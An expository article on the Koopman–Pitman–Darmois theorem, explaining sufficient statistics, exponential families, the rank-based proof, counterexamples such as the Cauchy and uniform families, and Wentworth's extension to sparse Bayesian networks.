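# The generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem and low-dimensional sufficient statistics

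## Sufficient statistics, exponential families and graphs

In statistics, a sufficient statistic is a summary of a data set that keeps all the information the data carry about some unknown quantity. The full data set is itself a sufficient statistic, but it grows with every observation. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a result of the 1930s, describes when a sufficient statistic can stop growing as more data arrive. For independent repetitions of one measurement, this is possible, roughly, only when the data come from an exponential family, a type of probability distribution with a particular algebraic form. *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, extends a weaker version of this result to variables that influence one another through a sparse network.

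### Likelihood and sufficiency

Suppose somebody flips a coin ten times and gets H H T H H H T H T H, seven heads and three tails. The coin lands heads with a fixed but unknown probability θ. This θ is the parameter, the constant that picks out one distribution from a family of candidates. The probability of this sequence is θ⁷(1−θ)³. As a function of θ with the data fixed, this expression is called the likelihood. It is about 2.3 times as high at θ = 0.7 as at θ = 0.5. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, argued for a separate word because likelihood is not a probability. One can compare the likelihoods of two values of θ, but likelihoods do not sum to one, and they do not give the probability that θ lies in some range.

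A statistic is any function of the data, such as the number of heads, the result of the third flip or the length of the longest run. Fisher saw the object of statistical methods as the "reduction of data", which meant replacing a mass of observations too bulky to grasp with a few numbers that keep as much as possible of the information about the parameter θ. He called a statistic sufficient if no other statistic from the same sample adds any information about the value of θ. Mathematically, the distribution of the data given the value of a sufficient statistic does not depend on θ.

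The number of heads passes this test. Each sequence of ten flips with seven heads has probability θ⁷(1−θ)³, and there are 120 such sequences, so the probability of seven heads in any order is 120 θ⁷(1−θ)³. Given seven heads, each sequence therefore has probability 1/120, whatever the bias of the coin. Somebody who knew only the count could put seven heads and three tails in random order and have a data set just as good as the original for learning about θ. The number of heads in the first five flips fails the test, because the distribution of the other five still depends on θ.

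An insufficient summary loses information, and Fisher calculated how much for a problem that mattered to astronomers, estimating the spread of normally distributed measurements. One can average either the measurements' absolute deviations from the mean or their squared deviations. Both methods approach the right answer as the sample grows, but using absolute deviations requires about 14 per cent more observations to reach the same accuracy.

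Bayesian statisticians define sufficiency differently. They give θ a probability distribution, the prior, then multiply it by the likelihood and rescale to get the posterior. A statistic is sufficient in the Bayesian sense if the posterior depends on the data only through that statistic. With a flat prior on θ, seven heads in ten flips give a posterior proportional to θ⁷(1−θ)³, with a mean of 2/3. Fisher thought priors of this sort arbitrary, and illustrated the problem by measuring the coin's bias by an angle φ, where sin φ = 2θ − 1, and making the prior flat in φ instead. The posterior for the same flips is then proportional to θ^6.5 (1−θ)^2.5, with a mean of about 0.68. This objection does not affect sufficiency, because both posteriors depend on the data only through the counts of heads and tails.

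Neither definition makes it easy to find a sufficient statistic. The factorization theorem does. Write f(x; θ) for the probability (or, for continuous data, the density) of the data x. Then T is sufficient exactly when one can write

f(x; θ) = g(θ, T(x)) · h(x),

where g depends on the data only through T(x), and h does not involve θ. Fisher already used a factorization like this as a restatement of his criterion. The MIT lecture notes *Sufficiency and Estimation* (2003) credit Neyman (1935) with a first form of the theorem, and Halmos and Savage (1949) and Bahadur (1954) with the general version, which covers any family whose members all have densities with respect to one common measure. For the ten flips, T = 7, g = θ⁷(1−θ)³ and h = 1. If the experimenter had written down only the total, the probability would contain the extra factor 120, which would go into h and change nothing. The theorem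 also explains why the two definitions agree in ordinary models. When we rescale to get the posterior, h(x) appears above and below the line and cancels.

A statistic is sufficient only relative to a model. If each flip of the coin might depend on the one before, the total number of heads is no longer sufficient, because the order of the flips also matters. Seven heads followed by three tails suggests such dependence in a way that a well-mixed sequence with the same total does not. The encyclopedia article *Sufficiency* warns of this problem in practice, noting that applied workers sometimes make questionable use of the concept to justify reporting only means and standard deviations.

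### Minimal sufficiency

The full sequence of flips, the pair (heads in the first five flips, heads in the last five) and the total number of heads are all sufficient. We can compute the total from either of the other two, but not the reverse. A minimal sufficient statistic is one that we can compute from every other sufficient statistic, so compressing it further would lose information. Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Sufficient Statistics* calls a statistic "necessary" if every sufficient statistic determines it, and minimal sufficient if it is both necessary and sufficient.

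One object is minimal almost regardless of the model, namely the likelihood function up to a constant factor. To see why, choose a reference value θ₀ and look at the curve

r(θ) = f(x; θ) / f(x; θ₀).

The curve r(θ) is sufficient because f(x; θ) = r(θ) · f(x; θ₀) is a factorization with f(x; θ₀) in the role of h. For any other sufficient statistic S, the factorization theorem gives r(θ) = g(θ, S) / g(θ₀, S), since h cancels. S therefore determines the whole curve, so the curve is minimal. The posterior is this curve times the prior, rescaled, so it is also minimal as long as the prior rules out no value of θ. Wentworth calls the posterior version the Minimal Map Theorem and starts his proofs from it. In the coin example, the curves for seven heads and six heads differ by a factor proportional to θ/(1−θ), which is not constant. Different totals therefore give different curves, and the total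 is minimal.

But a minimal sufficient statistic can still be long. The likelihood curve has a value for every θ, and whether a few numbers are enough to identify the curve depends on the family of distributions. If we assume only that n real measurements are independent draws from a single distribution, the sorted list of measurements is sufficient, as *Sufficiency and Estimation* notes. Sorting discards only the order in which the measurements arrived. Cavalcante and Patriota (2026), in *Version-Robust Methods for Identifying Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, treat a slightly narrower family, the densities symmetric about zero, where the minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted list of absolute values. This list also discards the signs, but it still contains n numbers.

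Their paper is mainly about a test used in many textbooks, which says that T is minimal sufficient if T(x) = T(y) holds exactly when the likelihoods of x and y are proportional. Cavalcante and Patriota show that this test is false in general, although it usually works and resembles the argument above. It can fail because a continuous distribution determines its density only up to sets of probability zero. For example, the sum is sufficient for two or more normal measurements with unknown mean θ and variance 1. For each θ, we can set the joint density to zero at one point of the sample space, choosing the points so that they cover every possible sample as θ runs over the real line. This changes none of the distributions, since a single point has probability zero. Yet for any two different samples there is now some θ at which one has zero likelihood and the other does not, so no two likelihoods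 are proportional. By the textbook test, the entire data set would then be minimal sufficient. This is impossible, because it would mean that we could recover all the measurements from their sum.

They repair this by first establishing sufficiency, which is usually easy by factorization, and then comparing likelihoods at only countably many values of θ. A countable union of sets of probability zero also has probability zero, so changing the densities on such sets can no longer spoil the comparison for every sample.

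They also refute a criterion due to Pfanzagl (1994), using a counterexample with four outcomes that have probabilities θ/3, 2θ/3, (1−θ)/3 and 2(1−θ)/3. The likelihoods of the first two outcomes are proportional, so a minimal summary has to merge them. But Pfanzagl's criterion checks whether the factors g are equal, not whether they are proportional. If the constants 1/3 and 2/3 are left inside g, the criterion wrongly identifies as minimal a summary that keeps all four outcomes apart. These cases are irregular or contrived, and they don't affect the coin example, but they show that the definition needs the qualifiers "up to a constant factor" and "except on sets of probability zero".

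### Exponential families

An exponential family is a set of distributions whose densities all have the form

f(x; θ) = h(x) exp(η(θ)·T(x) − A(θ)).

Here T(x) is a list of k functions of the data, η(θ) is a list of k functions of the parameter, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. A(θ) makes the probabilities sum to one. By the factorization theorem, T(x) is sufficient. The form is special because the data and the parameter interact only through the dot product. As a function of θ, the log-likelihood is a weighted sum of k fixed curves, minus A(θ). The data determine only the k weights and an irrelevant additive constant, so in this case a few numbers are enough to identify the likelihood curve.

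For a single coin flip, let x be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. This is the Bernoulli distribution, and its probabilities are

θ^x (1−θ)^(1−x) = exp( x · log(θ/(1−θ)) + log(1−θ) ).

So T(x) = x, η(θ) is the log odds log(θ/(1−θ)), A(θ) = −log(1−θ) and h(x) = 1. The values θ = 0 and θ = 1 must be excluded. An exponential is never zero, so all members of an exponential family assign probability zero to the same events. At θ = 0 or θ = 1 one outcome has probability zero, but for every θ in between both outcomes are possible.

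Now take n independent observations. Their densities multiply, which means that the exponents add:

f(x₁, …, xₙ; θ) = h(x₁)⋯h(xₙ) · exp( η(θ)·[T(x₁) + … + T(xₙ)] − nA(θ) ).

The result is again an exponential family with the same η, and its sufficient statistic is the sum of the individual ones. In the example, the exponent is 7 log(θ/(1−θ)) + 10 log(1−θ), the logarithm of the likelihood θ⁷(1−θ)³. An eleventh flip that lands heads changes the 7 to 8 and the 10 to 11. Even after a million flips, the number of heads and the sample size are all that need to be recorded. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, gives the general statement and its Bayesian counterpart, that for any prior, the posterior after n observations depends on them only through the k sums.

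The sums can be of a function of the observations rather than of the observations themselves. *Sufficiency and Estimation* gives the example of the gamma distribution with unit scale, whose density x^(θ−1) e^(−x) / Γ(θ) describes positive quantities such as waiting times. In exponential form, this density has T(x) = log x, so the summary of n observations is the sum of their logarithms or, equivalently, their product. Once we know the product, the sum of the observations adds no information about θ.

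Redundant statistics can make k look larger than it is. We could describe a coin flip by two numbers, x for heads and 1−x for tails, but they always add up to one, so either is redundant and the family needs only a one-dimensional summary. Dudley proves that we can always remove such redundancies, and that the resulting k is the same however we do it. He calls this k the order of the family, which is one for the Bernoulli family.

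Exponential families have a sufficient statistic of fixed dimension at every sample size. By the classical theorem, only exponential families have this property under conditions of smoothness and fixed support.

### Graphs and sparsity

The exponents add because the observations are independent once θ is fixed. In many datasets, they are still dependent. Five measurements from a greenhouse are one example. Outdoor temperature (O) and heater setting (H) affect indoor temperature (I), which affects how fast the soil dries. Soil moisture (M) then affects plant growth (G). We can write these dependencies as the arrows O → I, H → I, I → M and M → G.

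A diagram of this kind is a Bayesian network if the arrows never form a loop and each variable's distribution depends directly only on its parents, the variables with arrows into it. The joint distribution then splits into one factor per variable:

P(O, H, I, M, G | θ) = P(O | θ) · P(H | θ) · P(I | O, H, θ) · P(M | I, θ) · P(G | M, θ).

The parameter θ might describe the insulation of the walls and the drainage of the soil, and in principle it can enter every factor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of five terms, each involving one variable and its parents. Independent observations are the extreme case, a network without arrows, where each term involves a single variable. Wentworth's extension starts from this sum.

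The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know the values in the blanket, the other variables in the network give no further information about the variable. The blanket of the indoor temperature is {O, H, M}. Growth is outside it because growth depends on the indoor temperature only through soil moisture. The blanket of the heater setting is {I, O}. It includes the outdoor temperature, even though no arrow connects the two, because we need the outdoor temperature to interpret the indoor one. For example, a warm greenhouse is stronger evidence of a high heater setting in January than in July.

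We can also draw the greenhouse as a Markov random field, where the lines have no direction and each variable is independent of all the others given its neighbours. To convert the greenhouse network, we erase the arrowheads and add a line between O and H, because they share a child. Every variable's neighbours are then exactly its Markov blanket in the original network. The joint distribution is a product of clique potentials, factors that each depend only on a set of mutually connected variables. Here the sets are {O, H, I}, {I, M} and {M, G}. The conversion loses some information, because the undirected graph does not show that the outdoor temperature and the heater setting are independent until we learn something about the conditions inside. Undirected graphs are the natural choice for systems like the atoms of a crystal, where neighbours affect each other and the influence has no single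 direction.

A graph is sparse if each variable has few neighbours compared with the number of variables in the graph, so the term means little for a graph of five variables. In a chain of a thousand variables, each depending only on the one before, no blanket has more than two members. Wentworth's example is a circuit of NAND gates, two-input logic gates that are enough to build any digital computer. If each gate feeds two others, its blanket contains six variables, however large the circuit: two inputs, two children and one other parent for each child. Distant variables in a sparse graph can still be strongly correlated, as the first and last variables in the chain can be, so long as the influence passes through the variables between them. A single hub can make a graph no longer sparse. If the voltage of a shared power supply feeds directly into every gate, the blanket of that one variable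 is the entire circuit.

Fisher noticed the sufficiency property in 1920 and named it in 1922. Führer (2019), in *Exponentielle Familien, Suffizienz und das Theorem von Darmois-Koopman-Pitman*, finds its link with exponential families implicit in a paper Fisher published in 1934. Darmois (1935), Pitman (1936) and Koopman (*On distributions admitting a sufficient statistic*, 1936) then proved the theorem independently. In 2021, Wentworth's post *The Additive Summary Equation* gave the mathematics of summaries for sums of local terms, and a second post, *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, applied it to sparse networks.

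## The classical theorem on repeated normal measurements

A laboratory weighs the same metal block five times and gets 3, 5, 4, 8 and 5 milligrams above its nominal mass. Suppose the readings are independent draws from a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown. The density of a single reading x is

f(x; μ, σ²) = (2πσ²)^(−1/2) exp( −(x − μ)² / 2σ² ).

Multiplying out the square gives

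log f(x; μ, σ²) = (μ/σ²)·x − (1/2σ²)·x² − A(μ, σ²),

where A(μ, σ²) = μ²/2σ² + ½ log(2πσ²). This is the exponential form with T(x) = (x, x²). The five readings add up to 25 and their squares to 9 + 25 + 16 + 64 + 25 = 139, so the log-likelihood of the whole sample is

25·μ/σ² − 139/(2σ²) − 5A(μ, σ²).

The likelihood depends on the readings only through their sum and sum of squares. The readings 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7 also have the sum 25 and the sum of squares 139, so they would have given the same likelihood at every mean and variance. Koopman defined sufficiency by comparing samples in this way, as Gayen and Kumar (2022) explain in *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions*. In his definition, T is sufficient if the log-likelihoods of any two samples with the same T differ by an amount that does not depend on the parameter.

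If a sixth reading is 11, we add 11 to the sum, 121 to the sum of squares and 1 to the count, which gives 36, 260 and 6. The sample mean moves from 5 to 6, and the sample variance from 139/5 − 5² = 2.8 to 260/6 − 6² ≈ 7.3. We can do all this after discarding the first five readings.

We should discard the individual measurements only if we trust the normal model, because we cannot tell from the two sums whether it fits, as the blog post *Sufficient statistic paradox* warns. Under the model, the distribution of the data given the sums does not depend on μ or σ², so we can test the fit by checking whether the sample looks typical among samples with the same sums. Diaconis, Holmes and Shahshahani (2012), in *Sampling From A Manifold*, develop a test of this type, which Fisher had suggested, for the gamma distribution with unknown shape and scale. The sufficient statistics for that distribution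 are the sum and the product of the observations. The samples of size n that share both form a curved surface of n − 2 dimensions, and the test compares the real sample with random points on that surface.

### The theorem and its conditions

Exponential families always allow a running summary like this one. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem is the converse. It has four conditions:

- The observations are independent and all have the same density f(x; θ).
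- The density is positive on the same interval for every θ, and zero outside it.
- The logarithm of the density has a continuous derivative in x.
- For some sample size n, there is a sufficient statistic made up of k smooth functions of the data, where k is less than n.

The conclusion is that f(x; θ) is an exponential family with at most k terms in the dot product η(θ)·T(x).

Short statements of the theorem often omit its conditions. *Laws of thermodynamics for exponential families* (2025), for example, equates exponential families with the distributions that have a sufficient statistic of fixed dimension. This omission can make the theorem false. Harold Jeffreys stated the theorem in his *Theory of Probability* without requiring a fixed support, and *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) points out that the uniform distribution, one of his own examples, contradicts this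 version. The smoothness of the statistic also matters, because a sufficiently irregular function can encode many real numbers as one.

### Proof

Choose a reference value θ₀, and write

r_θ(x) = log f(x; θ) − log f(x; θ₀)

for the log-likelihood ratio of one observation. Because the support is fixed, this ratio is finite for every x in the interval. The observations are independent, so the ratio for the whole sample is a sum:

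R_θ(x₁, …, xₙ) = r_θ(x₁) + … + r_θ(xₙ).

If T is sufficient, R_θ depends on the data only through T, because the factor h(x) in the factorization theorem cancels.

Now differentiate R_θ in each observation. Only one term of the sum contains xᵢ, so the derivative in xᵢ is r_θ′(xᵢ). The n derivatives form a vector

v_θ = ( r_θ′(x₁), …, r_θ′(xₙ) ).

But R_θ is also a function of the k components of T, so by the chain rule, v_θ is a weighted sum of their gradients. Only the weights depend on θ. For a given sample, the vectors v_θ for all values of θ therefore lie in a single space of at most k dimensions, and any matrix with these vectors as rows has rank at most k.

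(The chain rule requires R_θ to vary smoothly with T, which we did not assume. We can do without it. If we move the data along a surface on which T is constant, R_θ is constant too, so v_θ is perpendicular to the surface. Except at samples too sparse to fill any region, the gradients of T span all the perpendicular directions.)

So far the argument has concerned one sample at a time. To learn something about the density, suppose that for k + 1 values of θ the functions r_θ′ were linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then we could find k + 1 points on the interval at which the table of their values, with k + 1 rows and k + 1 columns, has full rank. Since n is greater than k, some sample contains all of these points. Its matrix would have rank k + 1, which is impossible. (By continuity the same would be true of all nearby samples, so the exceptional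 samples do not matter.) At most k of the functions are therefore independent, and we can write all of them as

r_θ′(x) = c₁(θ)·b₁(x) + … + c_k(θ)·b_k(x).

All that is left is to integrate from some fixed point x₀ to x. Let B_j be the integral of b_j, and let d(θ) be the value of r_θ at x₀. Then

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) · exp( c₁(θ)B₁(x) + … + c_k(θ)B_k(x) + d(θ) ).

This is an exponential family, with the reference density f(x; θ₀) as h(x) and −d(θ) as A(θ).

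For the metal block, take the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 as the reference. Then

r′(x) = μ/σ² + (1 − 1/σ²)·x.

Whatever the mean and variance, this is a multiple of the constant function 1 plus a multiple of x. The vectors v_θ for the five readings are therefore all linear combinations of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (3, 5, 4, 8, 5), so they lie in a plane in five-dimensional space. Integrating 1 and x gives x and x²/2, and adding these over the readings gives the sum and half the sum of squares.

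The proof also shows why the observations must have a common distribution. The same functions r_θ′ appear in every coordinate of v_θ, so we can put the k + 1 points into any k + 1 places in the sample.

### The Cauchy family

The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped density,

f(x; θ) = 1 / ( π(1 + (x − θ)²) ),

where θ is the location of the peak. Its tails are much heavier than those of the normal distribution, so a reading far from the others is less surprising. It satisfies the theorem's conditions on the density, but it is not an exponential family.

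The two samples that had the same likelihood function under the normal model now have different ones. For 3, 5, 4, 8 and 5, the likelihood of the location θ = 5 is 1.36 times that of θ = 4. For 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, the likelihood of θ = 4 is 2.5 times that of θ = 5. The sum and the sum of squares therefore omit information about the location.

No other short summary would do better. Apart from a constant, the likelihood of n readings is one divided by

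(1 + (x₁ − θ)²) · (1 + (x₂ − θ)²) ⋯ (1 + (xₙ − θ)²).

This is a polynomial in θ of degree 2n with leading coefficient 1. Its roots are θ = xᵢ + i and θ = xᵢ − i for each reading xᵢ. If two samples have proportional likelihoods, their polynomials are proportional too, and since both have leading coefficient 1, they are equal. The polynomials then have the same roots, and the real parts of the roots are the readings, so the two samples contain the same readings, possibly in a different order.

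By the usual test for minimality, which *Minimal sufficient statistics* gives as a theorem, the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole sorted sample. Cavalcante and Patriota's objection to this test doesn't affect the result, because it is enough to compare the likelihoods at rational values of θ. A polynomial is determined by its values at finitely many points.

The rank argument gives the same answer from another direction. For a Cauchy observation,

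r_θ′(x) = −2(x − θ)/(1 + (x − θ)²) + 2(x − θ₀)/(1 + (x − θ₀)²).

If we let x take complex values, this function becomes infinite at x = θ + i, where the functions for other values of θ stay finite, so no finite combination of them can equal it. The functions r_θ′ therefore span an infinite-dimensional space, and no smooth summary with fewer than n components is sufficient for n readings. Denny (1972) proved a similar result for countable sets of outcomes in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*. If every outcome has positive probability under every parameter and the family is not exponential, then on some infinite set of samples a sufficient statistic can discard only the order of the observations.

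Gayen and Kumar discuss a relative of the Cauchy distribution, the Student distribution with density proportional to [1 + (x − μ)²/3σ²]^(−2). It also requires the entire sample, but μ and σ can be estimated from just the sum and the sum of squares if the likelihood is replaced with a criterion due to Jones and colleagues. This criterion depends on the data through the sum of a chosen power of their densities. Raising the Student density to the power −1/2 gives a constant times 1 + (x − μ)²/3σ². This is quadratic in x, so its sum over the sample depends on the data only through Σx and Σx².

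Gayen and Kumar call these two sums sufficient with respect to the new criterion. This is weaker than sufficiency in Fisher's sense, since the sums still lose part of the likelihood. Changing the criterion can also increase how many numbers a summary requires. For repeated binomial counts with two trials each, the total is sufficient in the ordinary sense, but with the power 1 in place of −1/2, one needs at least two of the observed frequencies of the outcomes 0, 1 and 2.

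### What Darmois, Koopman and Pitman proved

Georges Darmois published first, in a note of April 1935 less than two pages long. He gave the form exp(u(x)v(α) + r(x) + s(α)) for a density with one parameter α, added the version for several parameters, and claimed that the form is necessary and sufficient for a summary that exhausts the information. He meant it to cover discrete as well as continuous distributions, but he gave no proof and stated no conditions on the functions. Bernard Koopman had submitted his paper to the American Mathematical Society on 16 March 1935, three weeks before Darmois presented the note in Paris, though *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* puts the note about a year ahead of the other two papers.

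The rank argument above is a simplified version of Koopman's proof. He assumed that the density is nonzero on the region in question and analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point. He took as many statistics as parameters, and more observations than either. He concluded that the density has exponential form in a neighbourhood of each point, with no more terms than there are parameters. He wrote out the case of two parameters and three observations, where the matrix of derivatives is three-by-three and its determinant must be zero.

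Koopman needed the statistics only to be continuous. If the determinant were nonzero at some sample, three log-likelihood ratios would determine all three observations near that sample. The two statistics determine those ratios, so they would also determine the observations. Two continuous functions would then take a different pair of values at every point of a three-dimensional region, which is topologically impossible.

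Edwin Pitman, whose paper appeared in December 1936, started from Fisher information, which measures how precisely we can estimate θ from the data. It is the expected square of the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to θ. If a single statistic keeps all of this information, the derivative depends on the data only through that statistic. Setting θ to a fixed value shows that we can take the statistic to be a sum T = g(x₁) + … + g(xₙ). Pitman then argued that the derivative must be linear in T, of the form p(θ)T + q(θ), and integrated over θ to get the exponential form.

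Pitman's reasoning was less rigorous than Koopman's, but he covered more cases. He allowed one parameter to need several statistics. He also examined distributions whose range depends on the parameter and found that they generally do not form an exponential family. *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971) observes that both Pitman and Koopman assumed a density at least differentiable in x and in θ, whereas the proof above differentiates only in x.

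People usually state the theorem for summaries whose size stays bounded as the sample grows. Koopman's version is stronger because it applies at a single fixed sample size n, which only has to exceed the number of statistics. For example, if a smooth summary reduces six readings to five numbers, then the density is an exponential family with at most five terms, and five sums are enough for a million readings.

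Pfanzagl proved a still sharper result for families in which changing the parameter shifts or rescales the distribution. He required a single real-valued statistic that is continuous and equivariant, which for a shift means roughly that shifting all the data shifts the statistic correspondingly. Under regularity conditions, only normal distributions with unknown location and gamma distributions with unknown scale have such a sufficient statistic at any sample size above one. Therefore, for the Cauchy location family, no such statistic can combine even two readings without losing information.

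### Dynkin's rank

The number of components is an awkward measure of the size of a summary. For five readings, the pairs (25, 139) and (5, 2.8) each determine the other. In a 1951 article, Evgenii Dynkin treated a sufficient statistic as a way of dividing the possible data sets into equivalence classes, as the Korean blog post *Paper Review* explains. Both pairs divide the samples into the same classes, so on this view they are the same summary.

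Dynkin also defined the rank of a family of distributions. It is one less than the dimension of the space spanned by the constant functions and the log-likelihood ratios r_θ(x) for all θ, regarded as functions of x. One is subtracted because constants carry no information about the data. The rank doesn't depend on the choice of statistic or the sample size. The normal family has rank 1 if the variance is known, because every ratio is a multiple of x plus a constant. It has rank 2 if the variance is unknown, because the ratios also contain x² terms. The Cauchy location family has infinite rank.

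Under the theorem's smoothness conditions, the rank of a family determines how far we can compress a sample. In a family of rank r, a sample of r or fewer observations has no smooth sufficient summary with fewer components than the sample itself. For larger samples, exactly r sums are necessary. For example, if we know only that two normal readings have the sum 8 and the sum of squares 34, we can work out that they were 3 and 5, but not their order. The summary saves space only when there are three or more readings.

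The rank need not equal the number of parameters. Suppose that an instrument's standard deviation always equals the positive quantity θ that it measures, so that the readings have mean θ and variance θ². There is one parameter, but the log-density contains the terms x/θ and −x²/(2θ²), whose coefficients do not stay in a fixed proportion as θ varies. The rank is therefore 2, and we need both the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares. Darmois and Koopman matched the number of statistics to the number of parameters, so they did not treat such a case directly. Pitman allowed several statistics for one parameter, which covers this case.

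### Memory and conjugate priors

When data arrive in a stream, the rank is the number of running totals to store, in addition to the count. *Variational Bayes Inference in Digital Receivers* (2018) gives this saving in storage as the first motivation for exponential families. Each total gets longer by only about one digit for every tenfold increase in the number of readings. With a Cauchy model, however, each new reading multiplies the likelihood by another factor 1/(1 + (x − θ)²), so computing the exact likelihood later requires keeping every reading.

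Bayesian statisticians can store the prior in the same format. For an exponential family, choose a prior proportional to

exp( η(θ)·τ − mA(θ) ),

where τ is a list of k numbers and m is a single number, chosen so that the expression has a finite integral. Multiplying by the likelihood of n observations adds their summed statistics to τ and adds n to m. The posterior has the same form as the prior. Statisticians call such a prior conjugate, and it works as though it were a record of earlier data. Before weighing the block, the laboratory might have expected roughly what it would have learned from four readings of 4, 4, 6 and 6, which have the sum 20 and the sum of squares 104. Its prior would then be τ = (20, 104) and m = 4. After the five real readings, the posterior is τ = (45, 243) and m = 9.

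The theorem explains why priors like this are hard to find outside exponential families. Suppose a model's posterior always belonged to a family described by k numbers that depended smoothly on the data. The posterior determines the likelihood curve up to a constant factor, so these k numbers would be a sufficient statistic. If the sample had more than k observations and the theorem's other conditions held, the model would have to be an exponential family. Jeffreys included the theorem in his book but, as *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* notes with some surprise, never hinted at using it to construct conjugate priors.

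The statistician Persi Diaconis saw a paradox here in 1988, in a passage that *Sufficient statistic paradox* quotes. Statistics is useful because it reduces large amounts of data to a few numbers that people can interpret, but modern statistics also uses models far richer than exponential families. The theorem seems to rule out doing both, unless nature follows "highly specialized laws which no one really believes". The forum post *KPD is a weak obstruction* raises the same difficulty for brains, which summarize sensory data. They seem either to discard most of the relevant data or to somehow contain exponential families.

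To avoid the theorem's restriction, the post gives up independence. It assumes only that inferences do not depend on the order of the data, and represents the data by the power sums Σx, Σx², Σx³ and so on. This assumption alone saves no space, since it takes n power sums to recover a sorted list of n readings. To save space, the post must also assume that inferences depend only on the first few power sums. For independent readings that meet the theorem's conditions, this can be true only in an exponential family. So the method does restrict the choice of model, contrary to what the post suggests, and it allows more than the theorem does only where the observations are dependent.

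Diaconis suggested two ways around the paradox. One is to let the summary grow with the data, since the theorem is about summaries of fixed size. But Koopman's finite-sample version largely rules this out. For example, a summary whose length grows only as the square root of the sample size has two components for four readings, and if it is smooth and exactly sufficient, that case alone forces the density to belong to an exponential family. His other suggestion is to accept a summary that contains approximately as much information as the full data. The theorem does not rule this out, because its proof requires likelihood ratios to be exactly equal.

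## Uniform, discrete and encoded data that escape the theorem

Cauchy readings have no short exact summary because they meet the theorem's conditions but do not form an exponential family. A short exact summary can exist when one of the conditions fails. If the support can depend on the parameter, one number can be sufficient for a family that is not exponential. One number is sufficient for every family if the summary can be any function of the data, however irregular, but that number may have as many digits as all the data together.

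### Supports that move

Suppose buses leave a stop every θ minutes, and someone who arrives at three random times waits 2, 7 and 4 minutes. The waits are uniform on the interval (0, θ), so each has density 1/θ there and zero elsewhere. The likelihood of the three waits is θ⁻³ if θ is greater than 7, and zero otherwise. Waits of 7, 1 and 6 minutes would give the same likelihood, because only the longest wait matters when the number of waits is fixed. If a fourth wait lasts 9 minutes, the likelihood becomes θ⁻⁴ for θ above 9 and zero otherwise. We can work this out from the new wait, the old maximum and the count.

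The maximum is therefore sufficient at every sample size. But as Dudley points out, the family is not exponential, because its support depends on θ. For example, a 7-minute wait is possible when θ = 10 but not when θ = 5.

The proof of the classical theorem fails here at its last step, which integrates the derivatives of the log-likelihood ratio to recover the density. Take θ₀ = 10 as the reference value. For θ = 8, the log-likelihood ratio of one wait x is log(10/8) ≈ 0.22 when x is below 8, and minus infinity when x is between 8 and 10. At the sample (2, 7, 4), the derivative with respect to each wait is zero for every θ above 7. The matrix of derivatives therefore has rank 0, which is within the limit for a summary with one component. But integrating zero gives a constant, so the density at θ = 8 would have to be a multiple of the density at θ = 10, and the waits would carry no information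 about θ. In fact, the ratio of the densities drops from 1.25 to 0 at x = 8, where the derivative does not exist, and the position of this jump contains all the information about θ.

Truncation produces a mixture of the two kinds of summary. Suppose that waits follow an exponential distribution with unknown rate λ, but a faulty timer loses every wait longer than an unknown cutoff c. The recorded waits have density

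f(x; λ, c) = λe^(−λx) / (1 − e^(−λc)) for 0 < x < c.

If the observations 2, 7 and 4 come from an exponential distribution with rate λ truncated at c, the likelihood is λ³e^(−13λ) / (1 − e^(−λc))³ when c is greater than 7, and zero otherwise. It depends on the observed values only through their sum, 13, and their maximum, 7. Differentiating the log-likelihood ratio and integrating again would yield the sum but not the maximum. *Statistical Divergences between Densities of Truncated Exponential Families with Nested Supports* is about truncated families, yet its introduction characterizes exponential families as the ones with finite-dimensional sufficient statistics. The truncated family here also has a finite-dimensional sufficient statistic, but it is not an exponential family when c is unknown, because its support depends on c.

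If the only unknown is an upper cutoff c, the sample maximum is sufficient whatever the shape of the distribution. For example, if a Cauchy distribution with its peak at zero is cut off above c, the density below c is the original density divided by the probability of falling below c. The likelihood therefore depends on the data only through the maximum, apart from a factor that does not involve c. If the location of the peak is also unknown, we need the whole sample.

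### Packing several numbers into one

Even with a fixed support, the theorem's conclusion can fail if we let the statistic be irregular. Dudley gives the example of combining two numbers between 0 and 1 by alternating their decimal digits. From x = 0.314 and y = 0.271 we get z = 0.321741, and we can recover both numbers from z. (Some numbers have two expansions, such as 0.0999… and 0.1000…, so we need a rule for choosing one.) The same method works for a thousand Cauchy readings if we first map the real line into the interval from 0 to 1 with a fixed increasing function. The result is a one-component sufficient statistic, but recovering each reading to six decimal places takes six thousand of its digits.

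Interleaving the digits of x and y to form z is discontinuous. If y = 0.2718 and x falls from 0.5 to 0.4999, z falls from 0.52070108 to 0.42979198. Between such jumps z hardly changes. Changing the hundredth digit of x changes the 199th digit of z, and the gradient of z is zero at almost every pair (x, y). The rank argument assumes that a summary's gradients account for its changes, so it does not apply to z.

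Requiring continuity does not rule out all such codes. Koopman's topological argument excludes continuous codes that are one-to-one everywhere. But Denny (1964), in *A continuous real-valued function on E^n almost everywhere 1-1*, showed that for any number of variables there is a continuous real-valued function that is one-to-one outside a set of probability zero. Outside that set, the function's single value determines the whole sample, so it is sufficient for the Cauchy family and for any other family of densities.

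Izzo (2016), in *Existence of Continuous Functions That Are One-to-One Almost Everywhere*, proves the result for much more general spaces. His construction of such a function uses Cantor sets. We can make one by removing an open piece from the middle of an interval, then a piece from the middle of each remaining part, and so on forever. The resulting set contains no interval, but it has positive length if the removed pieces are small enough. Cantor sets exist in spaces of any dimension and are all topologically alike, so we can map a Cantor set in a thousand dimensions continuously and one-to-one onto a Cantor set in the line.

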